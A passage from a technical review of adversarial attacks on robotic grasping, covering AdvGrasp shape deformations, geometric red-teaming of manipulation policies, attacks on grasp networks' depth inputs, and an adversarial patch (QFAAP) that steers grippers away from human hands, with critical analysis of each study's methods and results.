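Here $w_g$ is the wrench that gravity exerts, $F$ lists the normal force at each finger, and $\mathcal{G}(w_g)$ is the set of normal forces that can balance the weight. Taking the maximum selects the smallest such forces. Two fingers level with the centre of mass must each press with a force of $mg/2\mu$, so the ratio is $\sqrt{2}\,\mu$, or about 0.85 at $\mu = 0.6$. The mass cancels out, so a heavier object of the same shape would score the same, and the attack has to change the geometry instead.

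One way is to move the centre of mass. If it lies a horizontal distance $d$ to one side of the line between the fingers, the weight twists the object about that line with a torque of $mgd$. Each soft fingertip can resist a twist of at most $\gamma f_n$, where $\gamma$ is the torsional friction coefficient, so each finger must press with at least

$$f_n \ge \max\left(\frac{mg}{2\mu},\; \frac{mgd}{2\gamma}\right)$$

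Once $d$ exceeds $\gamma/\mu$, the twist determines the required force, which grows in proportion to $d$. Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3 without giving a unit, so it's unclear how far off centre this happens in their simulations.

The second target is grasp stability, the same disturbance margin that underlies the EGAD scores:

$$GS = \min_{S \in \mathrm{ConvexHull}(\{W_i\})} \mathrm{dist}(0, S)$$

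$W_i$ is the set of wrenches that contact $i$ can apply for a fixed amount of squeezing. The convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that contains all these sets, covers every wrench the fingers can produce together. $S$ is one piece of the hull's boundary, and the margin is the distance from the origin to the nearest piece.

Tilting a contact face shifts the hull. In a two-dimensional example that ignores torque, two fingers on exactly opposite faces, with $\mu = 0.6$ and one unit of normal force to share between them, have a margin of 0.60. Tilting one face by 10 degrees lowers the margin to 0.51, and 20 degrees lowers it to 0.42. The grasp still holds in both cases, but a weaker push will dislodge the object.

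AdvGrasp minimises both quantities together, with a third term that keeps the surface smooth:

$$O' = \arg\min_{O}\; LC + \lambda_1\, GS + \lambda_2 \sum_{v}\Big(\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{v' \in N(v)} (v' - v)\Big)^2$$

The last term compares each vertex $v$ of the mesh with the average position of its neighbours $N(v)$, so it penalizes spikes and creases. It doesn't measure how far the object has deformed from its original shape, so it would penalize a smoothly stretched bottle only slightly.

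### Searching for a deformation

AdvGrasp deforms an object by drawing a box around it, spreading a grid of control points over the faces of the box, and moving those points rather than the mesh's vertices directly. Each vertex follows a weighted average of the control points, so shifting one point bends the nearby surface smoothly.

AdvGrasp uses simulated annealing, which shifts control points at random and recalculates the objective after each change. The algorithm keeps any change that lowers the objective and sometimes keeps one that raises it, which helps it escape from poor solutions. The chance of keeping a bad change falls as a parameter called the temperature falls. The temperature starts at 1,000 and shrinks by 2% at a time until it reaches 0.00001, after about 910 reductions.

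The grid spacing starts at 0.04, presumably in metres, and the scale of each move is 5% of the spacing, or two millimetres. Each time the cooling finishes, AdvGrasp halves the spacing and searches again from the deformed shape. In the fifth and last round, the control points are 2.5 millimetres apart and the moves are about an eighth of a millimetre. Early rounds can change the balance of the whole object, and the last ones mostly adjust the surface under the fingers.

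### Twenty objects in simulation

To test the method, Wang and colleagues assembled AdvGrasp-20, a set of 20 objects from the GraspNet-1Billion dataset, including a cracker box, a banana and a toy aeroplane. Each object has five two-finger grasps from Dex-Net 2.0's mechanical calculations, five two-finger grasps from the learned detector GraspNet, and five three-finger grasps from another learned planner, GenDexGrasp. They tried the grasps in the physics simulator PyBullet and kept only those that lifted the object.

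A grasp fails in these tests if the object slips more than 0.02 metres or rotates more than 10 degrees. This is a strict rule, since a box that tilts by 11 degrees may still be firmly in the gripper. The group took three measurements:

- Minimal grasp force is the smallest force that lifts a 1-kilogram object. The simulation starts at 50 newtons and reduces the force by 0.2 newtons at a time until the object slips.
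- Maximal lifting mass is the heaviest object the gripper can lift when each finger presses with 50 newtons. The mass starts at 1 kilogram and rises in steps of 0.1.
- Maximal external disturbance is the hardest push the grasp withstands at 1 kilogram and 50 newtons. Each push lasts eight milliseconds, and the object must stay put for pushes from 50 directions before the force increases.

The table averages the published results for the combined attack over the 20 objects and counts how often it worked.

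| Measurement | Gripper | Average before | Average after | Objects worse / better / unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal grasp force | Two-finger | 19.8 N | 26.1 N | 14 / 6 / 0 |
| Maximal lifting mass | Two-finger | 3.6 kg | 3.1 kg | 16 / 1 / 3 |
| Maximal disturbance | Two-finger | 32.8 N | 21.6 N | 16 / 3 / 1 |
| Minimal grasp force | Three-finger | 11.8 N | 19.9 N | 16 / 3 / 1 |
| Maximal lifting mass | Three-finger | 5.8 kg | 3.1 kg | 20 / 0 / 0 |
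| Maximal disturbance | Three-finger | 43.0 N | 27.4 N | 16 / 4 / 0 |

All six averages got worse. The three-finger gripper lost the most lifting capacity and ended up no better than the two-finger one.

With two fingers, however, the attack reduced the required force for the mustard bottle, bowl, racquetball, toy aeroplane, camel and shampoo bottle. The force fell from 15.5 to 9.7 newtons for the camel and from 21.9 to 14.0 newtons for the shampoo bottle, so by this measure the attack made both considerably easier to lift.

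Combining the two targets is part of the problem. An attack on lift capability alone raised the two-finger force on 18 objects, and an attack on stability alone raised it on 16. Wang and colleagues also note that attacking lift capability alone usually works better against gravity. They weighted the stability term by 10,000. If their stability scores are on the same scale as EGAD's, which run from 0.0005 to 0.004, the weighted term would be between 5 and 40, while the lift term would be less than 1. Lift capability would then have had little effect on the search. Even on resistance to pushes, the combined attack did only slightly better than the stability attack, lowering the average to 21.6 newtons rather than 22.0.

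Some of the measurements are hard to reconcile. The force a grasp needs should be proportional to the object's weight. The deformed shampoo bottle needed 14 newtons at 1 kilogram, so 50 newtons should hold about 3.6 kilograms, but the measured limit was 2.2 kilograms. For the knife, the measured limit was higher than expected. Its required force rose fourfold, to 39.9 newtons, yet at 50 newtons the gripper could still lift 3.5 kilograms. Perhaps the simulated lift involves movements that a static calculation leaves out, or the results vary a lot from run to run. The published table has one number per object and no error bars, so small differences in it mean little.

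A more basic gap is that the group compared its three attacks with the original objects but not with a control, such as random deformations of the same size. Every grasp in the benchmark had already passed a lifting test on the original shape, so almost any dent near a finger could be expected to do some harm. The deformed objects are harder to hold with the chosen grasps, but without a control it is unclear how much of this is due to the optimisation.

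### Two printed objects filled with lead

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues chose one grasp each for the tomato soup can and a bottle of Dabao SOD lotion. They 3D-printed the original and deformed versions as hollow halves, put lead balls inside to bring the mass to 1 kilogram, and lifted them with a Robotiq two-finger gripper. The gripper lifted the original lotion bottle and dropped the deformed one at 30 newtons. At 20 newtons, it lifted the original soup can and dropped the deformed one.

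These forces are close to the simulated limits. In simulation, the lotion bottle needed a grip force of 27.9 newtons before the attack and 32.8 after it, and the soup can needed 16.2 and 32.0. Each test force lies between the two values, so the original should hold and the deformed version should slip. That is encouraging for the simulator, but it also shows that the attack works only within a narrow range of forces. A robot that squeezed harder would probably have held both deformed objects, since at 50 newtons the simulated gripper lifted up to 3.7 kilograms with the deformed bottle and 3.3 with the deformed can.

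Printing an object changes its mass as well as its material, so the lead was essential. If a hollow can weighed 100 grams, the deformed version would need a grip of only about 3 newtons, and a 20-newton grip would easily hold either the original or the deformed can. An attack on lift capability can therefore look harmless on a light plastic copy and still work on a full container.

The lead creates another problem, because the position of the balls determines where the object balances. Moving half the mass of a 1-kilogram object by one centimetre shifts its centre of mass by five millimetres, which could be more than the shift caused by the deformation. Wang and colleagues don't report measuring the centre of mass of the finished objects. If the balls settled differently in the deformed can, that could have caused or contributed to the drop.

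Friction also changes from the simulations, which assume $\mu = 0.6$. The coefficient for printed plastic against the gripper's pads could be higher or lower, and the paper labels and metal of real packaging would differ again. The group compared printed originals with printed deformed versions, which should largely cancel out this difference. But the finest changes to the surface may disappear among the ridges between printed layers, because desktop printers commonly build objects in layers 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres thick, about the size of the moves in AdvGrasp's final round.

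Tests on two objects with one grasp each show that the attack can work outside a simulator, but not how often it does, particularly as the paper gives no number of repeated lifts and simulation had already predicted success for both objects. Testing the camel or the shampoo bottle would have been more informative, because the simulated force for those objects moved in the wrong direction. Refilling the cans with the balls in different positions would also have been more informative.

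### Whether the 2019 objects were more conspicuous

Wang and colleagues attack a single grasp because, in their view, trying to make an object hard to grasp from every angle, as with the 2019 Berkeley objects, complicates the optimisation and often produces unrealistic, conspicuous shapes. This is plausible, since an attacker can defeat one grasp by altering only the surface under the fingers and perhaps the object's balance, while defeating every grasp requires changes all over the object.

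The Berkeley cube is a poor example of the problem, however, because Ackerman's article, which Low reposted, describes the objects as looking easy to grasp. Wang, Tseng and colleagues also required the objects to resemble the originals, and did not make every grasp fail.

The criticism applies more to complicated shapes. Ackerman reports that adversarial versions become harder to create as shapes grow more complex, and the Berkeley group's generative method produces new shapes instead of slightly editing an existing one. Journalists also disagreed about how the objects look. Robitzki, in *Engineers Build “Adversarial Objects” to Confuse Grabby Robots*, treats them as an example of bizarre shapes that robots fumble.

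No measurements have established which method's deformations are less noticeable. Wang, Han and colleagues calculated three geometric distances between their original and deformed meshes, but they did not calculate the same distances for the Berkeley objects or ask people whether they could see the changes. They conclude only that their deformations meet the requirement of imperceptibility "to some extent". A fair comparison would use the same starting object and the same limit on deformation for both methods.

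### What a learned classifier makes of the same grasps

Wang and colleagues also tested the original and deformed objects with PointNetGPD, a neural network that labels a proposed grasp good or bad from the measured surface points around it. They compared its labels with simulated lifts, this time counting a grasp as bad if the object moved more than 0.03 metres or 10 degrees from its expected position. Most grasps on the deformed objects were bad by this measure, but PointNetGPD did not reliably label them as bad.

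The group attributes this to the network's reliance on local geometry. That makes sense for the attack on lift capability, because points near the fingers don't show where the rest of the mass lies. It is a weaker explanation for the attack on stability, which tilts the surfaces in the network's input. The tilt may have been too slight to affect the classification, or the network may never have learned to use it.

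The comparison also lacks bad grasps on ordinary objects, because the benchmark had filtered them out. A classifier that approved nearly every grasp would do well on the original objects and miss most of the failures on the deformed ones, even if the deformations themselves did nothing to fool it.

The deformed object is harder to hold at the chosen points, and PointNetGPD also misjudges it, even though AdvGrasp never used that network in its search. A robot relying on such a classifier to veto bad grasps would therefore get little protection. Simulating the lift would catch more of these grasps, but only if the robot had an accurate model of the deformed object, including its mass and balance.

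## Geometric Red-Teaming: small shape changes that make a trained policy fail

A deformation that defeats one stored grasp may not affect a robot that can choose another. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for shapes that make a complete trained policy fail, whatever grasp or movement it picks. Red-teaming is a computer security term for attacking a system to find its weak points. The group, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, deforms an object in simulation, runs the policy on the new shape, and uses the result to decide which shapes to develop further. They call the shapes that make the policy fail CrashShapes.

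The search solves

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{J}\big(\pi, D_\theta(M)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_\theta(M) \in \mathcal{G}(M)$$

where $M$ is the object's original mesh, $D_\theta$ is a deformation with settings $\theta$, and $\mathcal{J}$ measures how well the policy $\pi$ does on the deformed object. The policy is frozen, so its weights stay the same throughout. $\mathcal{G}(M)$ is the set of physically plausible versions of the object. No formula defines this set, so in practice plausibility depends on which points of the mesh the search may move and how the rest of the surface follows.

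### Choosing which points to move

Goel and colleagues control each deformation with handle points, which are vertices that move, and anchor points, which are vertices that stay fixed. Picking these points by hand takes time, and a person may overlook a weak spot, so they use a vision-language model, ChatGPT-4o, to choose the handles.

A program first marks 25 numbered points on the object, favouring detailed regions and symmetrical pairs. It then sends the model four views of the object, along with the points' coordinates. In response to the first prompt, the model proposes several groups of points that could serve as handles and briefly describes what moving each group would do. For a bowl, it proposed one group to widen or narrow the rim, another to alter the side profile and a third to change the height or depth.

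The second prompt instructs the model to rank these groups mainly by whether similar objects exist in the real world, and secondarily by whether the handles offer a good way to make a grasping policy fail. The model has no information about how the policy behaves, so it makes an educated guess about where the policy is weak. It chose poorly on industrial parts such as USB connectors, which the researchers attribute to the rarity of such parts in its training data. A person can choose the handles for those parts instead.

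### Deforming the mesh smoothly

Moving a handle vertex alone would pull a spike out of the surface. To spread the movement, Goel and colleagues borrow the first stage of a mesh-editing method, *As-Plausible-As-Possible* (2023). It gives every triangle of the mesh a Jacobian, a 3-by-3 matrix that describes how the triangle stretches and turns. Neighbouring triangles share vertices, so an arbitrary set of Jacobians usually doesn't fit together into one surface. The method finds the vertex positions that come closest:

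$$V^* = \arg\min_V\; \|LV - \nabla^T A J\|^2 + \lambda\,\|K_a V - T_a\|^2$$

In the first term, $J$ stacks the Jacobians of all the triangles, $\nabla$ measures how positions change across each triangle, and $A$ weights the triangles by size. $L$, the Laplacian, relates each vertex to its neighbours. The term is small when the triangles of the new surface stretch and turn almost as $J$ specifies.

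In the second term, $K_a$ selects the anchor vertices from $V$, $T_a$ contains their required positions, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly to enforce those positions. Without anchors, the problem has no unique solution because shifting the whole object leaves the first term unchanged.

A separate loss, $\|K_h V^* - T_h\|^2$, measures the squared distance between the handle vertices and their targets. The program adjusts the Jacobians by gradient descent to reduce this loss, solves for the vertices again, and repeats. Because it changes the Jacobians rather than moving the vertices directly, the surface around a handle bends along with the handle. According to *As-Plausible-As-Possible*, solving once with both handles and anchors as fixed targets leaves the Jacobians unchanged and distorts the mesh.

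The original method has a second stage, in which an image-generating model pushes the shape towards a realistic appearance. Goel and colleagues left out this stage, which raised the time per shape from 22 seconds to 10 minutes. It also distorted the connector head of a USB plug, the part that enters the socket. Although the group had anchored the head, it deviated about 60 times as far from the original shape with the second stage as without it.

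### Why the search has no gradient

The step from handles to mesh is differentiable, so a program can calculate how each vertex responds when a handle moves. But Goel and colleagues run the policy in Isaac Gym, a physics simulator that returns the outcome of a rollout without derivatives, so the gradient can't be calculated from the outcome back to the handles. For grasping and insertion, the outcome is also just success or failure, and small changes in shape often leave it the same and then suddenly flip it. White-box access to the policy would not solve this, because the gradient would still have to pass through the contact between gripper and object.

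The search therefore relies on trial and error:

1. Draw ten sets of handle displacements from a normal distribution.
2. In each set, pick half the handles at random and add noise to their displacements.
3. Deform the mesh accordingly and split it into convex pieces, which the physics engine can process reliably.
4. Run the frozen policy on each shape from many random starting positions.
5. Keep the shapes with the worst results, copy them until there are ten again, and return to step 2.

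After ten rounds, the program returns the shape on which the policy performed worst in any round. A search takes half an hour to four hours on one graphics card.

In *Solving Challenging Dexterous Manipulation Tasks With Trajectory Optimisation and Reinforcement Learning*, Charlesworth and Montana (2020) designed the scheme to plan movements for simulated robot hands. They copied the best candidates unchanged because a precise solution may turn up only once, and averaging it with others would destroy it. They added noise to only some of the dimensions because, if everything changes at once, a good part of a candidate rarely survives long enough for the search to improve the rest. They compare this to DNA mutations, where a few changes per generation can accumulate.

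A useful dent near the gripper's fingers can persist while the search tries changes elsewhere. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 on a mesh scaled to fit a unit cube, because larger values often made surfaces pass through themselves. If this figure refers to handle positions, which the paper leaves unclear, it would be 0.2 millimetres per move for a bottle 20 centimetres tall.

### Grasping, insertion and drawer opening

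The grasping experiments test Contact-GraspNet, a pre-trained 6-DoF grasp detector, on 22 YCB household objects. Six simulated depth cameras around the object produce a nearly complete point cloud. The robot executes the highest-ranked valid grasp, lifts the object, and moves it 10 centimetres sideways and back. The attempt fails if the object slips out. Each shape gets 64 attempts with varied positions and orientations.

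In the insertion task, a robot arm pushes a plug into a socket. Goel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two policies for this, one that receives a point cloud and one that receives only positions and poses. They gave each shape 128 attempts. In the third task, a policy that also uses no images pulls open a cabinet drawer. Its score is the distance the drawer opens, up to 39 centimetres, averaged over 4,096 attempts.

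The final drop is the largest relative fall in score that the search found. For example, a 76.3% drop would lower the robot's success rate on an object it normally grasps 80% of the time to about 19%.

| Task | Handles chosen by the model | Handles chosen by hand | With limited handle movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping, 22 objects | 76.3% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| Insertion, positions and poses only | 67.4% | 74.0% | 60.9% |
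| Insertion, point cloud | 77.7% | 71.7% | 43.4% |
| Drawer opening | 61.9% | 98.9% | 44.7% |

The version with limited movement uses the model's handles for grasping and hand-chosen handles for the other tasks.

For grasping, the search took 7.3 rounds on average to halve the success rate with the model's handles, and 9.1 with handles chosen by hand. The other policies took between 6 and 10 rounds. These speeds are only approximate because the published measures of speed don't all agree. For hand-chosen handles on the point-cloud policy, the paper reports that success first halved in round 10 and that the area under the curve of relative drop in success against round number was 5.98. But a curve that stayed below 50% for nine rounds and ended at 71.7% could have an area of at most about 5.1.

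Neither people nor the model chose better handles on every task. Goel and colleagues suggest that people picked points that matter for contact, while the model picked points that change the plug's appearance, which affected the point-cloud policy more. That fits the insertion results, but the differences are only about six percentage points. On the drawer, the model's handles were plainly worse, since they added far more complexity to the shape than the hand-chosen ones and still caused a smaller drop.

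### How much comes from the search

AdvGrasp had no comparison with random deformations, but Goel and colleagues include one. They repeated the grasping experiment with unguided random noise in place of the search, and with handles drawn at random in place of the model's choice:

| Handles | Random noise | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| Chosen by the model | 65.1% | 76.3% |
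| All candidate points | – | 71.4% |

Random noise on random handles produced a 63.3% drop. The search and the model's handles together added 13 percentage points, so Contact-GraspNet is vulnerable to many deformations and the search mainly finds harmful ones sooner. Using every candidate point as a handle gave the search the most freedom, but it caused a smaller drop than using the model's selection and distorted the objects more.

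The group's calculation of the final drop also inflates these numbers. The program tests about 100 shapes and reports the lowest score, and with 64 attempts per shape, some scores will be low by chance. If no deformation had any effect and the attempts were independent, an object with a true success rate of 80% would still have a lowest score of around 67%, a relative drop of 16%. At 25%, the minimum for including an object, the lowest score would be around 11%, a large enough drop to count as "catastrophic" under the group's 50% threshold. Chance alone cannot explain an average drop of 76.3%, but testing each final shape again on fresh attempts would have given a fairer figure.

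The size of the deformations is also hard to judge. Goel and colleagues report the change in shape complexity, measured, as in EGAD, by the entropy of vertex angles. For grasping, the typical increase was 0.041, or 0.002 with limited movement. But because this measure depends only on angles, it would not change if an object were enlarged uniformly, even if the object no longer fitted between the fingers.

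The version with limited movement gives a more direct guarantee. It sets a budget $\tau$ in metres for the average distance that the $m$ handles move:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|d_i\| \le \tau$$

If a candidate exceeds the budget, the program scales all its displacements down by the same factor, preserving their directions. The drops then range from 43.4% to 60.9%, so most of the effect remains under tighter limits. Because the budget limits the average displacement, it still allows one large dent. With four handles and a budget of 5 millimetres, one handle could move 20 millimetres if the others stayed still. Goel and colleagues avoid claiming that the changes are invisible, because they consider visual subtlety subjective.

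### Printed plugs, a bottle and a screwdriver

For tests on real robots, the group 3D-printed two deformed USB plugs and deformed versions of two YCB objects, a mustard bottle and a screwdriver. They also printed the original shapes in the same plastic. An xArm 6 robot attempted to insert each plug 40 times, and a Franka arm attempted to grasp each of the other objects 20 times.

| Printed object | Attempts per shape | Success on original | Success on CrashShape |
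|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first CrashShape (CS-1) | 40 | 90% | 22.5% |
| USB plug, second CrashShape (CS-2) | 40 | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 20 | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 20 | 90% | 35% |

The real robot inserted the original plug in 36 of 40 attempts but CS-1 in only 9. These were new attempts on shapes the search had already selected, so luck during the search cannot explain the difference. Success rates in simulation were 25% for CS-1 and 45% for CS-2, close to the real results. The grasping failures also occurred on the real robot, although it had one depth camera and the simulation had six.

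This is stronger evidence than AdvGrasp's two demonstrations, although it still rests on four deformed prints of three objects. The group didn't print random deformations, so the real tests can't show how much worse CrashShapes are than ordinary variation in shape. The plugs also went through the same splitting into convex pieces before printing, partly because some of the raw meshes had holes or thin surfaces that couldn't be printed. If the original plug wasn't split this way, some of the difference could come from the splitting.

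### Fine-tuning on the failing shapes

Goel and colleagues then continued training the insertion policies on a mixture of CrashShapes and the original plug, a step they call blue-teaming. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps towards actions that earn more reward. They fine-tuned two versions of the policy without a point cloud, one for each printed plug, and trained the point-cloud policy on five other CrashShapes together.

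| Fine-tuned on | Tested in | CrashShape, before → after | Original plug, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-1 | Simulation | 25% → 87.8% | 96% → 87.5% |
| CS-2 | Simulation | 45% → 93.8% | 96% → 96% |
| Five point-cloud CrashShapes | Simulation | 31.3% → 81.3% | 86% → 87.3% |
| CS-1 | Real robot | 22.5% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| CS-2 | Real robot | 55% → 82.5% | 90% → 95% |

The real robot ran the simulation-trained policies without further training. The paper reports that fine-tuning did not reduce success on the original plug, which seems right for CS-2 and the point-cloud policy. For CS-1, however, success on the original plug fell by 8.5 points in simulation, more than chance would usually produce in 128 attempts. Success on the real robot also fell, from 90% to 85%, though this is a difference of only two attempts out of 40.

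The group did not test any fine-tuned policy on a failing shape that was absent from its training, although testing the CS-1 policy on CS-2 would have needed no new prints. The project's website, *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), says each policy was tested on its own CrashShape and the original plug. The group also did not rerun the search on the fine-tuned policies, and doing so would probably have found new CrashShapes. The recovery to 90% therefore shows that a policy can learn a particular difficult plug, which is useful in a factory where the plug is known, but not that it has become robust to changes in shape.

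A search that takes hours per object is too slow to supply varied training data. Goel's master's thesis, *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (2026), trains a diffusion model, CrashGen, on deformations that earlier searches found. Given an object's point cloud, CrashGen takes seconds to propose a deformation meant to make the policy fail, and in simulation it succeeded for over 80% of objects outside its training set. Goel then fine-tuned Contact-GraspNet on a mixture of these deformed shapes and the originals. It grasped objects new to the network more reliably than a version fine-tuned on the originals alone. The largest gains were 21% in simulation and 30% with a physical arm, though the averages may be lower.

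### Separating sight from contact

When a CrashShape makes Contact-GraspNet fail, the network may have predicted a poor grasp, or the shape may be harder to hold. Both problems seem to occur. In their real-robot examples, Goel and colleagues describe a badly placed grasp on the screwdriver and a slipping grasp on the bottle. They acknowledge that their method finds failures but does not identify their causes.

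*ShapeGen* (2026), which presents a method for generating training data with varied shapes, reports a similar mix of failures for policies trained on five demonstrations per task. On unfamiliar objects, some attempts failed because the learned movement no longer lined up the parts that had to meet, and others because the input was too different from the training data.

The policies without a point cloud help separate these causes. The insertion policy receives 24 numbers: seven joint positions, the pose of the robot's hand, the target pose, and the remaining displacement between the two poses. (The paper also lists a point-cloud encoder among the components of both insertion policies, but none of these 24 numbers describes the plug.) Two plugs of different shapes produce identical inputs until contact moves the arm differently. The search still lowered this policy's success by 67 to 74%,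 almost as much as the 72 to 78% for the point-cloud policy. Changes in contact are therefore enough to make most insertions fail, even when the policy receives no information about the plug's shape.

Subtracting one range from the other would not give the share due to vision, because Goel and colleagues searched for different shapes against each policy, and the policies also differ in how well they insert the original plug. Running both policies on the same CrashShapes would be a cleaner test, but the group did not do this. They also did not have the robot touch a deformed plug while its cameras showed the original one, or the reverse, which a simulator would allow.

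In at least one set of experiments, the group anchored the plug's connector head, so the part that enters the socket kept its shape while the body could change. On the real robot, a deformed plug rotated in the gripper when it touched the socket. If the printed plugs had the same anchors, they most likely failed because the gripper held the body less firmly and the original movement overloaded that grip.

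But the fine-tuned policy inserted CS-1 in 90% of real attempts with the same gripper and still without seeing the plug. A better movement was evidently possible, perhaps with gentler pressure or a slightly different angle of approach. The policy has a memory of its recent inputs, so it may also have learned to detect resistance and adjust. CS-1 was probably harder to hold than the original, and the first policy's actions also didn't suit it. The failure therefore belongs partly under both labels, and a low success rate alone would not have shown that the policy's part could be corrected.

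The drawer policy's result is harder to interpret. Manually chosen deformations cut the opening distance by 98.9%. The policy receives joint positions and velocities, the drawer's movement, and the direction and distance from the hand to a recorded grasp pose on the handle, but no image or point cloud. The deformed handle may have been difficult to hold. However, if the recorded pose stayed where the original handle had been, the robot may have reached for a place where there was nothing to grip. In that case the policy would have been given the wrong grasp position, and a system that measured the handle's new position might open the same drawer without trouble.

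## Changing what grasp networks read: attacks on depth images and point clouds

An attacker can also change the image that the grasp network receives without changing the object. The object is then as easy to hold as before, so any extra failures should come from the network choosing worse grasps. *Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks* (Alharthi and Brandão, 2024) describes a digital attack that alters the intensity of a single pixel and a physical attack that places a barely visible sphere in the scene. King's College London's *Cybersecurity* page lists the paper and its code, along with a study Brandão co-wrote on physical attacks on robot motion planners.

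An attacker needs access to the camera's software or its connection to the robot to change one pixel, but only needs to reach the workspace to place a sphere. One pixel is about a thousandth of the 32-by-32 depth image that Mahler and colleagues feed to GQ-CNN. It can still matter because a planner of this type searches for antipodal pairs at edges in the depth image, and one wrong depth value can look like an edge.

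According to Wang and colleagues in *AdvGrasp*, these attacks lower predicted grasp quality but do not necessarily disrupt the grasp itself.

### When a changed score changes the grasp

Because the robot executes the top-ranked grasp, an attack has to change the ranking. Suppose a planner has three candidate grasps on a mug, with these invented numbers:

| Candidate | True chance of holding | Normal score | All scores halved | Best grasp lowered | Bad grasp raised |
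|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 95% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Rim | 90% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sloping base | 20% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| **Robot's choice** | | Handle | Handle | Rim | Sloping base |

The robot still grips the handle when an attack halves every score, even though the attack looks severe. Lowering only the best score makes a difference of five percentage points because the second-best grasp is nearly as good. The dangerous attack raises the score of a bad grasp until it ranks first, which also raises the average predicted quality. A fall in predicted quality is therefore a poor measure of harm. It is better to measure the true quality of the grasp the robot executes, either by calculating it from the object's real geometry or by lifting the object.

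Some robots attempt a grasp only if its score reaches a set minimum. Halving all the scores could stop such a robot without making it drop anything, and the stoppage would still be expensive in a warehouse.

The clearest physical evidence that manipulated scores change what a robot does comes from a group that used the technique to protect people.

### A patch that steers the gripper away from hands

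Networks that can grasp unfamiliar objects may also treat a human hand as something to pick up. *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (Li, Beuran and Chong, 2025) describes two ways this leads to a collision. The robot may try to grasp the hand itself, or it may reach for an object beside the hand and hit the hand with its open fingers.

Their method, QFAAP, digitally pastes an adversarial patch over the hand in the camera image. The patch is designed to raise the hand's grasp score, because the group had found in earlier experiments that an object with a high score lowers the scores of objects within about a centimetre of it. After the network has scored the altered image, the program sets the hand's own score to zero. The hand and its neighbours then have low scores, so the robot picks something else.

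The group does not explain in detail why high scores suppress nearby ones. The training labels may be responsible, because they assign a score of 1 to the central third of each marked grasp and 0 everywhere else. The network may therefore learn to give low scores to the area around a very good grasp.

Li and colleagues optimise the patch on a dataset of grasping images while keeping the network's weights fixed. At each step they paste the patch at a random size and position, then adjust it to reduce this loss:

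$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[-\mathbb{E}(Q_i^p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_i^p) + \gamma\,\big|\min Q_i^p - \max \tilde{Q}_i^p\big|\Big] + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{tv}$$

$B$ is the number of images in the batch, $Q_i^p$ contains the scores inside the patch in image $i$, and $\tilde{Q}_i^p$ contains the scores outside it. The first term rewards a high average score. The variance term, with $\alpha = 0.1$, discourages a patch with a few high scores and many low ones. The third term, with $\gamma = 0.5$, compares the lowest score inside the patch with the highest score outside it. If the inside score is lower, the optimiser can shrink the gap by raising the patch's scores or lowering those around it. The last term, with $\beta = 0.1$, smooths differences between neighbouring pixels.

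The finished patch is a rectangle, but hands come in many shapes and poses. For each camera frame, a separate network therefore marks which pixels belong to the hand, and the program keeps only the part of the patch inside this mask. Cutting the patch up like this could weaken it, so the program refines it with a few gradient steps:

$$x'' \leftarrow \Pi_{[x'-\epsilon,\;x'+\epsilon]}\Big(x'' - \delta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_h}{\partial x''}\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_h = -\mathbb{E}(Q^h)$$

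Here $x'$ is the image with the patch over the hand, $x''$ is the refined version, and $Q^h$ contains the scores inside the hand. Each step moves every pixel in the hand by $\delta = 0.008$, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the hand's average score. (The published formula has $\delta$ inside the sign function, where it would have no effect, so this report uses the usual form.) The operator $\Pi$ keeps each pixel within $\epsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031, of its starting value. The robot experiments used five steps, but a pixel that moves in the same direction every time reaches this limit just before the end of the fourth, so the fifth doesn't change it.

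### How often the robot hit the hand

The group mounted a camera on a UFactory 850 arm and tested QFAAP with GR-ConvNet, a network that scores every pixel of an image as a possible grasp. In each trial, a hand stayed still within half a centimetre of the object with the highest score. This placement is close to the worst case, so the collision rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

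| Method | Collisions, moderate clutter (100 grasps) | Collisions, heavy clutter and several hands (150 grasps) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 62% | – |
| Hand's score set to zero | 58% | – |
| Zeroed area extended by 10 pixels | – | 50.7% |
| Scores reduced gradually over 15 pixels | – | 36.7% |
| QFAAP | 16% | 13.3% |

Setting the hand's score to zero made almost no difference, because the robot still reached for the object next to the hand. QFAAP cut collisions from 62 to 16 in 100 grasps, far more than chance could explain. It did not move or alter any object, so changing the scores alone changed what the robot grasped.

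The comparison with the extended zeroed areas is less decisive. A margin wide enough to cover the neighbouring object would prevent the robot from choosing that object. Li and colleagues kept the margin to 10 pixels because a wider one would rule out too many safe grasps, but the table doesn't include wider margins, so it doesn't show how many safe grasps would be lost.

The trials also lack a version that fills the hand with random noise or a flat colour. Covering the hand with any unfamiliar pattern might disturb the neighbouring scores, so it's unclear how much of the benefit depends on optimising the patch. In a separate set of 100 grasps per method, the robot hit the hand 20% of the time when the patch was made without the gradient steps and 12% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

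In another experiment, the hand approached one of two objects, and the network's top choice moved to the other more often as the hand got closer. This happened in 17.4% of 195 trials at 2 centimetres, 47.6% at 1 centimetre, 81.0% at half a centimetre and 93.3% on contact. A hand 2 centimetres from the target thus gets little protection. Whether that is dangerous depends on how far the open fingers extend past the object.

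QFAAP also depends on the network that finds the hand. If that network misses the hand, the program neither applies the patch nor sets the hand's score to zero. Even when everything works, a collision rate of 13 to 16% in difficult cases is too high for QFAAP to replace other safety measures.

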